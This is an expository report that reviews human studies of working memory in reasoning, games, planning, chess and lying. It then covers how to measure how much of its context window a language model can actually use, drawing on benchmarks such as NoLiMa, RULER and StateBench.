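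To check that the second tasks really occupied working memory, Hagemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 60 students, replacing the reasoning problems with three memory tests. The choice of second task accounted for between 32% and 48% of the variation in memory scores, compared with 13% for reasoning on the same measure. They argue that the second tasks should have hurt both about equally if working memory and reasoning were nearly the same thing, so reasoning must depend on much besides working memory.

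That conclusion is reasonable, but "only 15%" understates the effect. The published statistics imply that students who produced random digits solved about 6.6 of the 18 problems, while the others solved about 9.7, a difference of one standard deviation. The percentage is low partly because only a quarter of the students produced random digits. If half had, the same difference would have accounted for about 20% of the variation.

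The 15% isn't comparable to the 50% or more of variation that working memory and reasoning share in many correlational studies, because the share in an experiment depends on how hard the second task is and how many people do it. An easier second task would have given a smaller figure, even though working memory would be just as important.

In the random-digit group, reasoning fell by less than memory did, but not by a trivial amount. The group scored between 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations below the other groups on the three memory tests. That gap somewhat understates the effect on memory, since counting and key pressing had also lowered scores on two of the tests.

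The results for counting and key pressing bear more directly on AI, because these tasks mainly occupy storage. Both took up enough working memory to lower scores on two of the memory tests, but neither had a detectable effect on reasoning. Occupying attention did impair reasoning, which fits the attention account that Engle's laboratory favours. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of half a standard deviation.

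Earlier experiments that Hagemann and colleagues review broadly agree. When Gilhooly and colleagues (1993) had people work through arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C", producing random numbers made them slower and less accurate, but repeating numbers in order or pressing keys did not. Klauer and colleagues (1997) also found that producing random numbers reduced accuracy, but in their experiment repeating "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" slowed people down a great deal, which nobody has explained well.

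Rao and Baddeley (2013) had people solve an easier version of Raven's matrices while counting backwards in twos. They took much longer, but there was no clear difference in errors between the conditions. Hagemann and colleagues suggest that a second task continually takes time away from thinking and refreshing what is in memory. People can make up for this on an easy problem by working longer, but on a hard one the pieces fade from memory before they can be put together.

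Loading experiments show that disrupting working memory makes reasoning worse, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from reduced capacity. Producing random digits, for example, involves remembering, choosing, checking and suppressing habits, and any of these could interfere with reasoning. Switching between two tasks also takes time.

### Whether capacity matters more on demanding problems

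Researchers can also test the capacity account without changing anyone's memory, by checking its prediction that capacity matters most on the most demanding problems.

Raven's matrices suit this test because researchers can count the rules in each problem. In an easy one, the shapes in two columns might add up to the shape in the last. A harder one might combine three rules: each row has one diamond, one square and one triangle; one line in each row is dark, one striped and one clear; and the lines in a row all point the same way. On the capacity account, the correlation between memory and success should rise with the number of rules.

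Burgoyne and colleagues (2019) tested this on 256 students. They used two complex span tasks and a purer measure of capacity, in which people see a set of coloured squares for a fifth of a second and then judge whether one has changed. These are the correlations with solving a problem, after a correction for differences in how widely the scores varied:

| Rules in the problem | Memory for coloured squares | Complex span |
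|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

None of the differences within a column was significant, and the complex span figures trend in the opposite direction from what the capacity account predicts. Problems with more rules were harder, but people with more working memory had no greater advantage on them than on problems with fewer rules.

Little and colleagues (2014) did find that working memory correlated more strongly with success on harder Raven's problems. In their sample, working memory and total Raven's score correlated at 0.56, compared with about 0.34 in an earlier study that found no such increase. They also noted that nearly everyone solved the easy problems, which can make the correlation rise with difficulty for purely statistical reasons. Even if working memory capacity alone decided who solved a problem, the correlation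 could be no higher than about 0.47 for a problem that 95% of people solve, and about 0.80 for one that half of people solve.

In *Past reflections, present insights*, Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2025) reviewed this literature and reported that most studies, including Burgoyne and colleagues', had found no significant increase. They then tested 543 people on three complex span tasks and Raven's matrices. The result was the same whether they ranked the problems by difficulty or by number of rules. A latent-factor analysis also did not support the capacity account.

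The weak point here is using the number of rules to measure how much a person has to hold in mind at once. A person can work out the rule for shapes, cross off the answers that break it, and only then look at the lines. Handling four rules one at a time takes little more working memory than handling one, so the number of rules may instead measure how much work a problem takes. A better test would use problems that people can't solve one rule at a time.

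Even so, the results count against the view that more capacity brings large gains. They also fit the idea that attention affects easy and hard problems alike. If people work around the limits of their memory by breaking problems into steps, extra capacity helps them less than it seems.

### Removing memory and adding it

Studies of humans support a causal role for working memory in reasoning, but the evidence comes mostly from loading working memory rather than training it. Doing a demanding second task at the same time lowers reasoning scores by as much as a standard deviation, and random assignment rules out a difference in ability between the groups as the explanation. No training method has raised reasoning scores by a comparable amount.

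The size of the change in working memory may explain part of the asymmetry. Producing random digits lowered memory scores by more than a standard deviation, while training raised scores on dissimilar memory tests by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody has tested what doubling a person's working memory would do.

If the memory gain in the training trials was genuine, the data limit the benefit of a small increase in working memory. Dividing the top of Rodas and colleagues' interval for fluid intelligence by their average gain in working memory gives 0.118 / 0.18, or about 0.66. One standard deviation of extra capacity could therefore improve reasoning by anything from nothing to about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The trials set no useful limit if the gain was mostly practice.

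It is also possible that reasoning really responds differently to losses and gains in working memory, because working memory beyond what a problem requires doesn't help. The return exponent would then be well above zero when capacity is below the requirement, and zero when capacity is above it.

Similarly, an evaluator who shortens a model's context and sees its score fall has not shown that a longer context would raise it.

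## Whether people with more working memory plan, bargain and lie better

People with better short-term memory do slightly better in games of strategy. Occupying people's memory with another task makes them worse at some games but not others. Working memory also matters for planning and lying, but stored knowledge and practice can partly substitute for it.

### Levels of strategic thinking

Economists often study strategy with a guessing game, the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins a prize. The best choice depends on how far ahead the other players think:

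- Level 0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50.
- A level 1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and picks 25.
- A level 2 player expects the others to pick 25 and picks 12.5.
- A level 3 player expects the others to pick 12.5 and picks 6.25.

Each further level halves the number again, towards 0. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching, so 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium.

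Picking 0 rarely wins, though. In *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*, Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012) ran the game with about 420 students in groups of 20, and the winning number tended to be about 10. A level 2 player, who picks 12.5, would then beat someone who reasoned all the way to 0. A player wins by thinking one level deeper than the group, so someone who can think ten levels deep has no advantage over someone who can think three levels deep unless the opponents also think deeply.

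The calculation also needs little working memory, because each step halves the last answer and the player can then forget the earlier ones. Noticing that the step repeats is harder, and judging where the other players will stop is harder still.

Good reasoners do play this game better. In Carpenter and colleagues' correlational data, students with the highest college entrance scores missed the winning number by about 9 on average, compared with 25 for those with the lowest. In a 2016 study, also correlational, David Gill and Victoria Prowse had people play repeated rounds. Those with higher reasoning scores thought at higher levels, settled at 0 more often and earned more. They also adjusted to their opponents' ability, while weaker reasoners did not.

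In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of other skills. Their 141 students played in fixed groups of three and took two tests, a pattern-completion test of reasoning and a test of judgement in awkward situations at work. Higher scores on either test alone predicted a higher level. When they put both scores into the same model, reasoning kept its effect, but the effect of judgement shrank and was no longer significant.

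These studies measured reasoning, which *Working memory, intelligence, and life success* (Mashburn, Burgoyne and Engle, 2023) treats as related to working memory but distinct from it, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory. The more direct evidence that Carpenter and colleagues review is mixed. Rydval and colleagues found that working memory predicted reasoning in simple guessing games. Georganas and colleagues found that neither an IQ test nor a short test of reflection reliably predicted who would reach the first three levels.

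### Memory span and strategic play

Devetag and Warglien, in *Games and Phone Numbers*, tested memory itself. They measured the digit spans of 67 students, which ranged from five to eight, and gave them three games against an imaginary opponent who always made the best move. One of the games goes like this:

1. You can stop and take 20 points, or pass.
2. If you pass, your opponent can stop, which gives them 20 points and you 10, or pass back.
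3. If your opponent passes back, you can take 30 points and leave them with 10.

Your opponent gets 20 points by stopping and only 10 by passing back, so they will stop and you won't get the 30. Passing therefore earns you 10, and you should take the 20 at once. The second game was a small table of payoffs in which the opponent had one obviously best choice. The third was a riddle about two children with muddy faces, each of whom has to work out from the other's silence that their own face is dirty.

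Students with longer memory spans got more of the three games right, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The riddle had the strongest correlation, at 0.22. The other two were about 0.16, and neither was significant at the 5% level. A three-question test is noisy, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger. The students also had unlimited time and could see the games throughout, which reduces the need for memory.

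This study is correlational, and digit span measures storage without processing. Engle and colleagues had found that this kind of memory barely helps predict reasoning once working memory is known. Students with long digit spans may therefore have done better because they were better reasoners, with little help from the extra storage.

### Playing with a number in mind

Carpenter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked 54 students to remember a seven-digit number while playing, and paid them $5 if they could still recall it at the end. They compared these students with 64 who had played the same games without having to remember a number.

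One of the games is a race in which two players take turns removing one, two or three pennies from a pile, and whoever takes the last penny wins. With 15 pennies, the first player should take three and leave 12. Whatever the opponent takes, the first player can then leave eight, then four, then none. The students moved first against a computer that exploited every mistake.

| Pennies | Winning first move | Won without a number to remember | Won with a number to remember |
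|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Take 1 | 83% | 65% |
| 10 | Take 2 | 38% | 22% |
| 15 | Take 3 | 36% | 20% |

Students who had to remember a number won about half a game fewer out of three than students who did not. The two groups attended different sessions, but their average scores on Raven's matrices were almost the same, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was about as large with five pennies as with 15, even though the longer game takes more steps to solve. Similarly, Burgoyne and colleagues had found that the advantage of having more working memory was no larger on Raven's problems with more rules.

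The beauty contest results were less clear. Carpenter and colleagues asked players to predict the others' numbers before choosing their own. Players with a number to remember made worse choices given their own predictions, and their most common mistake was to pick a number near the average they expected instead of half of it. But their choices were only 0.29 further from the winning number on a scale from 0 to 20, well within the margin of error. Their mistakes partly cancelled out because they expected less of their opponents and also played less well themselves.

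*Cognitive Load and Strategic Sophistication* (Allred, Duffy and Smith, 2014) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 people played some games while remembering a string of nine ones and zeros and others while remembering a string of only three. In one game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 10 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 10 more. A level 0 player picks 10, a level 1 player picks 9 and a level 2 player picks 8.

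People picked numbers about half a point lower while remembering the longer string, which made them look more strategic. Allred and colleagues suggest that these players knew they were at a disadvantage, expected a sharper opponent and so reasoned one step further. But a lower number doesn't necessarily earn more. In equilibrium, players pick 10, 9, 8 and 7 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Against such an opponent, picking 10 earns 10 points. Picking 8 also earns 10 on average, because there is a 0.2 chance that the opponent picks 9, which adds 10 points to the 8.

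In their beauty contest, the longer string seemed to make people less strategic, but only when they knew nothing about what the others had to remember. It had the opposite effect on people who knew that about half the group had the longer string. The abstract of the published version, *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication* (2016), concludes that the effect of memory load does not persist across classes of games. The load may have been too light, since people recalled the longer string correctly 97% of the time and it did not significantly increase their errors on simple sums.

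A game of hide and seek shows why a better memory may be worth little against some opponents. Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, had 130 students play 100 rounds against a computer. The student picks Up or Down while the computer tries to guess which. A correct guess leaves the student with nothing. Otherwise, Up earns 1 point and Down earns 2. A student who picks at random, with a two-thirds chance of Up, can expect the same earnings whatever the computer does:

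- If the computer guesses Up, the student earns 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 of a point.
- If the computer guesses Down, the student earns 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 of a point.

Even a computer with a perfect record of the earlier rounds cannot lower this average. In a game like this, a weaker player can limit a stronger player's advantage by being unpredictable.

The students were not very good at being unpredictable, but Duffy and colleagues found no strong evidence that memory load made them worse at it. They earned 0.74 points per round while remembering a six-digit number and 0.73 while remembering a single digit. After adjusting for which computer strategy they faced, they still scored slightly higher under the heavier load. They did improve more from round to round under the lighter load. Duffy and colleagues think the students experimented too much early on under that load and did not have time to make up the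 lost points. Each student played only 50 rounds with each load, so free memory might have helped in a longer game.

Geng and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between earnings in games of this kind and scores on Raven's matrices or a maths test.

### Repeated dilemmas and bargaining

Memory is more obviously useful when the same players keep meeting, since each can react to what the other did before. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each score 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

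Allred and colleagues describe two experiments that put a load on people's memory while they played repeated versions of this game. In 1998, Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind found that people under a heavier load used less complicated strategies. Duffy and Smith (2014) found, in a version with several players, that people with a lighter load adapted better to earlier results and defected more near the end, when the others had little time left to retaliate. Having more memory free seems to have made people better at serving their own interests, and so less cooperative.

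A very long memory of past play can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, reports that this happened in an experiment with people by Ma and colleagues (2021). According to Liu and colleagues, the players held grudges and were overwhelmed by the noise in the long history.

If your partner defects by mistake in round 3 and you look back only two rounds, the mistake is gone by round 6, but if you look back 50, you can hold it against them through round 53. Cooperating less can still be the better strategy when a partner keeps exploiting you. A longer history is also different from a larger working memory, which might help a player tell a mistake from a pattern.

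There is little evidence on bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) gave the people making the offers something else to remember and found no effect on what they offered. But the game has only one offer and one reply. Negotiating a contract with many clauses, with both sides making concessions over several weeks, would demand much more of memory.

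Even large effects of memory load need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. *Learning From (Failed) Replications* describes an experiment in which load had a large effect on charitable giving, but the same researchers then failed to reproduce the effect.

### Planning and chess

The Tower of London is a common test of planning in which people rearrange coloured balls on three pegs to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. In a 1999 experiment, Louise Phillips and colleagues had people do a version of it alongside a second task. People planned worse when the second task occupied the central executive, much as they reasoned worse in Hagemann and colleagues' experiment. When they had to keep repeating a word, which mainly blocks silent rehearsal, they planned better than they did with no second task.

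In later experiments, Phillips and colleagues found that telling people to plan the whole solution before touching anything did not improve their results. People can plan a few moves, make them and look again, so they don't have to remember the current state of the puzzle. Correlational studies differ on how much working memory matters for these puzzles. Marilyn Welsh and colleagues found in 1999 that working memory and the ability to hold back a response predicted a large share of the differences in scores. Josef Unterrainer and colleagues found in 2004 that fluid intelligence predicted planning, but memory span did not.

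Chess requires planning against an opponent, and strong players remember positions from real games better than weaker players do. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds. The master put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master's advantage disappeared. Later studies found that stronger players keep a small advantage with random positions, but it is far smaller than with real ones.

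Chase and Simon concluded that the master did not have a larger working memory than the other players but could fit more into each chunk. A master sees a castled king behind its pawns as one familiar pattern, while a beginner sees five or six separate pieces. Simon estimated that masters know tens of thousands of such patterns. They also associate many of these patterns with a good move, so they have fewer possibilities to consider.

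Expert chess players can draw on their knowledge, but they still need working memory to work through a new position. Trevor Robbins and colleagues had players of widely different strengths do a second task while looking for the best move. Blocking silent rehearsal made no difference. Tasks that occupied the visuospatial sketchpad or the central executive made players choose worse moves, and strong players were affected about as much as weak ones.

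Differences in memory explain little of the variation in chess skill. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between short-term memory and chess skill, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For fluid intelligence, the correlation was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. One explanation is that players gradually come to rely more on knowledge and less on raw ability. Another is that less able players give up, so the adults who still play are more alike in ability. These studies are correlational, so their results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

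### Lying

Suppose you are selling a car with a failing gearbox and tell the buyer that a garage replaced it last year. An honest seller would only have to remember what happened, but you have to keep in mind the truth, so that you don't let it slip, as well as the story you have told and what the buyer knows. If they have seen the service record, the garage you name has to appear in it. When they ask what the new gearbox cost, your answer has to fit your story and what they know without revealing the truth.

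If lying takes working memory, people with less of it free should lie less. Van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) tested this with 173 people in *Limited capacity to lie*. The participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that a higher number would earn them more. Those with a light memory load reported suspiciously high numbers. Those with a heavy load reported lower numbers, much like those honest people would report.

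However, adding a point to a die roll is a very simple lie, and nobody asked follow-up questions. The heavy load may have left people with less mental capacity to justify cheating to themselves, without making the lie any harder to tell. The experiment therefore shows that load affects how much people lie, but it doesn't test how well they lie.

Studies of children separate the two better. Typically, a researcher asks a child not to look at the answers to a quiz, leaves them alone with the answers, and later asks whether they looked. Many children look and then deny it. The researcher then asks a question that would expose a careless liar, such as how the child knew an answer nobody could have guessed.

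In 2011, Angela Evans and Kang Lee studied lying in 8- to 16-year-olds and measured their working memory, planning and ability to hold back a response. These skills predicted how sophisticated the children's lies were, but not which children lied. Tracy Alloway and colleagues (2015) found that 6- and 7-year-olds who kept their lies consistent had better verbal working memory than those who revealed they were lying. The two groups did not differ in visuospatial working memory.

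These studies are correlational, and a child with good verbal memory may also be more articulate or better at guessing what an adult will believe. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Liyang Sai and colleagues found only a small correlation between children's lying and executive function, the group of mental skills that includes working memory.

Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2008) made lying harder for adults by asking them to tell their story backwards. Liars who did this showed more signs of deception than those who told their story in the usual order, and police officers who watched the interviews were better at spotting the lies. Telling a story backwards is difficult for honest people too, but they can draw on a memory of what happened.

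Preparation makes lying easier. Someone who has settled on a story and rehearsed answers to the likely questions can recall many of them from long-term memory, much as a chess master recognises a familiar position. Working memory then matters most when the liar gets an unexpected question.

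## Measuring how much of its context a model can use

Leading AI models now accept about a million tokens at a time. They can find a single sentence almost anywhere in that text, but some of the strongest lose track of a number that changes repeatedly within 64,000 tokens. An evaluator therefore has to measure usable context separately for each kind of task.

### From 512 tokens to a million

OpenAI's first GPT model could process about a page of text in 2018. Less than six years later, Google announced a model that could process several long novels.

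| Date | Model | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a larger version |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 |
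| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576 |

*What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) described the window of Gemini 1.5 as the longest of any large model yet. Going from 512 tokens to a million takes almost 11 doublings, so the longest windows had doubled about every six months. Growth at the leading laboratories then mostly stopped, and the current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed close to one million tokens. If growth had continued at the earlier pace, their windows would now hold about 40 million. Meta advertised 10 million for one of its Llama 4 models in 2025.

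Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same window for the company's cheaper current models as for Claude Fable 5.2. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input because the window also has to hold the answer. OpenAI gives the same two limits for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. TrustList adds that a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much per input token, so users have a reason to stay well below the limit.

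The window can also depend on how someone accesses the model. According to AI Toolbox, developers get 1,048,576 tokens with the Gemini 4 models, but free users of the Gemini app get 32,000.

### How to measure effective context length

The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still performs a given task above a stated threshold. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose a type of task, such as finding one fact or adding up many.
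2. Fix the difficulty, so that every version of a question requires the same facts and the same reasoning.
3. Lengthen the input with text that has no bearing on the answer, and vary where the necessary facts appear.
4. Set a threshold before looking at the scores, either as a fixed score or as a share of the model's score on short inputs.
5. Find the longest input at which the model stays above the threshold, without having dropped below it at a shorter length.

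Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *NoLiMa*. They hid one sentence in a long text made from books and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. These are the scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a window of 128,000 tokens:

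| Input length in tokens | Score | Share of the score on very short inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 98.0% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 95.7% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 89.2% | 90% |
| 16,000 | 81.6% | 82% |
| 32,000 | 69.7% | 70% |

Modarressi and colleagues set the threshold at 85% of a model's score on very short inputs. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on those, so its threshold was 84.4%. It scored above that at 8,000 tokens and below it at 16,000, so its effective context length on this task was 8,000 tokens, about 6% of its window. With a threshold of 95%, it would have been 4,000 tokens, and with one of 80%, 16,000. Newer models would do better, but their effective context lengths would depend just as much on the choice of threshold.

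The number of questions matters too. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, used 100 questions per task to test ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. With 100 questions, a score of about 85% has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points either way. If a model gets 88% at one length and 82% at the next, chance alone could explain why it seems to have crossed the threshold.

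How a benchmark counts length also matters. Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128,000 tokens, but they split the text at spaces, so they were counting words. At three-quarters of a word per token, their longest inputs were about 170,000 tokens by the usual count.

### What the main tests measure

In the best-known test, the needle in a haystack, testers put one sentence, the needle, somewhere in a long document and ask the model about it. Google Cloud's *Long context* relies on this kind of result when it advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can do well by matching words, much as a search function does. Chroma's *Context Rot* warns that near-perfect scores on this test have led people to assume that models do equally well on other tasks with long inputs.

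*NoLiMa* removes the words that a question shares with the sentence needed to answer it. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models that Modarressi and colleagues tested scored less than half of what they scored on short inputs. The test is closer to how people use documents, since someone looking for a legal risk rarely knows which words the contract uses for it. But each question still depends on only one sentence in the text and one or two associations, so a model could do well on the test and still fail at a task that requires combining ten clauses.

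OpenAI-MRCR tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for instance for a poem about tapirs. It then has to reproduce the second of those poems, which it can't identify by matching words alone because every poem is about tapirs. Scores on this kind of test have risen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a version with eight matching items and a million tokens of text, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

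RULER, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), adds tracing and counting. In one task, the text contains X1 = 12345, then much later X2 = X1, then X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. In others, it has to find the most common words in a long list. When RULER came out, all the models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed its threshold at that length.

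*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) used RULER to compare small models that differed only in whether attention was split among many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. Each model had 3 billion parameters and the same training, which included sequences of 262,144 tokens. The scores below are out of 100, and the RULER scores are averages over seven lengths from 4,000 to 262,144 tokens.

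| Width of each head | RULER | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| 512 | 58.5 | 50.5 |

Tokui and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so the exact gaps could be partly luck, although three runs of a smaller model showed the same order. All the designs got worse at the longest lengths. An evaluator could not have used either window size or scores on short tasks to identify which model made the best use of a long text.

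Questions about real documents are more realistic. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including reports, novels and computer code. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, while guessing gives 25%. The questions are hard enough to require real understanding, but they differ from text to text, so if scores fall with length, the reason may be that the longer texts had harder questions.

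AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require combining information from several real documents. Nearly all the document sets are about 100,000 tokens long, so the score can't show the length at which a model starts to fail. AA-LCR is also one of nine tests in the firm's overall index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports an index score of 61 for that model, but a high index score could come mainly from the other eight tests, such as those on science questions and coding.

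### Tracking facts that change

In most of these tests, the answer or the evidence for it is in the text. But a negotiator or a software agent often needs to work out something that isn't written down, such as how much of a budget remains after 300 purchases. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests this separately from recall. It has six tasks on tracking a changing state, such as following code files through a series of edits, and six on learning patterns from past observations.

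The most informative results come from StateBench, a benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November. The model reads a list of changes to several variables and has to give their final values. There are four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | One line |
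| Overwritten | x = 4, then later x = 2 | The last line that sets x |
| Updated from its own value | x = x + 5 | Every update since x was last set |
| Swapped | x and y trade values | Where each value has moved |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the benchmark when variables were set once or overwritten. When variables were updated using their own current values or swapped, the models' accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have windows of about a million tokens, so their effective context length on these harder tasks is at most about 6% of the window.

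Errors that accumulate could explain much of this. Suppose a model handles each update correctly with probability 0.999 and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting the final value right after n updates is roughly 0.999ⁿ:

- After 100 updates, it is 90%.
- After 1,000 updates, it is 37%.
- After 10,000 updates, it is less than 0.01%.

An overwritten variable is much easier to track, because the model only has to find the last line that sets it, however many updates came before it.

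StateBench doesn't follow the second step of the procedure above, because its longer inputs also contain more changes and so take more work. The fall to chance is therefore not purely an effect of length. StateBench derives all four versions of a problem from the same original, with the same number of variables and the changes in the same places. The models coped with overwritten values at lengths where they failed on swaps, so length can't be the whole explanation.

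A model that is allowed to write and run code could solve these problems with a short program, provided the changes are as explicit as "x = x + 5". Real changes are often less explicit. A user might mention in March that they take the 8 am train to work and in June that they have moved to night shifts, without saying that the first fact is out of date. The assistant has to infer that from the second statement.

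Real tasks also differ in how much they depend on state tracking. StateBench counted the steps in samples of Python code at which changing a value could alter the final result. Some samples had very few such steps, others had a great many, and fewer fell in between. An agent needs little more than retrieval to work on code with few of these steps, but it has to follow nearly every step when the code has many.

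*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) compares models that see a full conversation with models that use an external memory system instead. On LongMemEval, an existing test with questions about long chat histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% with the full history in its context window, 65.6% with the paper's own memory system, StateMem, and 59.4% with another system, Mem0. These are single runs with written reasoning turned off, so the one-point difference means little. The choice of memory system mattered more than whether the model could see the full history.

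### Why models use less than they can read

A fact's position in the context affects whether a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed this by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. With no documents it got 56% right, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth document. Current models are nearly perfect at finding a single fact, so position can have little effect on that task, but it could still matter when they have to combine several facts.

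A longer text also contains more competition for attention. Take the formula for attention weights from the first section, and suppose that the relevant token has a score 10 points higher than all the others, which are tied. Its share of the attention among n tokens is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

This gives the relevant token a 96% share among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep a 96% share among a million tokens, it would need an advantage of about 17 points instead of 10. Real models have many heads, and training can teach some of them to make sharper distinctions. Tokui and colleagues found that a small share of heads do most of the retrieving. In the version of their smaller model with narrow heads, these made up about 7% of the heads that could attend to the whole text.

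Distractors make it harder for a model to find the right answer in its context because they resemble that answer. Suppose a contract sets a deadline of 30 days, and two earlier drafts in the same folder say 45 and 60. The drafts would get high attention scores for the same reasons as the contract. In 2025, Chroma found that adding distractors lowered models' test scores, by amounts that varied with the model and the distractor.

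*Unable to Forget* tested whether models from 2025 or earlier could ignore outdated values. The models read a stream of updates to the same labels and had to report only the latest value for each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the models often answered with an earlier value. The four newer models did well on StateBench's overwritten values, so this weakness has probably shrunk, although the two tests use different formats.

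Longer inputs can make a model perform worse even when the added text contains nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave five models padded problems in mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, depending on the model and the task, even though the researchers had checked that the models could still recite the relevant passages word for word. It also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked attention to the padding so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

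That last condition rules out distraction as the only cause. Another possible cause is that models reason less well when the relevant text is far along in the sequence, because training contains fewer examples like that. Du and colleagues had some success by having the model first copy out the relevant passages and then solve the problem from the copy, which in effect turns a long task into a short one. A model that does this without prompting will have a longer effective context length than one that doesn't, even if their attention works equally well. The amount of training on long sequences also matters, as does compaction, which avoids long inputs altogether.

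### Giving models human memory tests

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's working memory directly, with tests designed for people. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave ChatGPT the N-back task. Its performance dropped as N rose from 1 to 3, much as people's does, and the researchers concluded that the model's working memory has a similar limit.

Hu and Lewis (2025) dispute this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* They gave the task to a range of open models and found that the models scored poorly at least partly because they didn't understand the task or didn't stick to it. A model that is supposed to compare each letter with the one two places back may compare it with the previous letter instead. It will then score low on the 2-back task, but that score doesn't measure how many letters it can hold.

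The later study of 15 open models complicates both views, because attention usually landed on the right letter even when the model missed a match. Misunderstanding which letter to compare therefore can't explain most of the misses. Nor can too little capacity, since a model that ran out of capacity would have lost the letter. The remaining explanation is interference from the other letters.

An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by looking at which errors a model makes. If the model treats every letter that matches the previous one as a 2-back match, it is probably following the wrong rule. If it starts correctly and gets worse later in the list, it may be losing track of the instructions. If its errors are concentrated on letters one place off, interference looks more likely.

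None of these results can be converted into an effective context length. Each list in the study of 15 models had 24 letters, which take up perhaps 50 tokens, or 0.005% of a million-token window. An evaluator could use n-back performance to judge how well a model keeps similar items apart, which matters when the context contains distractors or outdated values, but not to judge how the model handles longer text.

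### How the measurement goes wrong

The most common mistake is to report the advertised window instead of the effective context length. Suppose an older model has a window of 200,000 tokens and an effective context length of 32,000 on the task of interest, while a newer model has a window of a million and an effective context length of 64,000. The window has grown fivefold, but usable memory has only doubled. Better training could also increase usable memory without changing the window.

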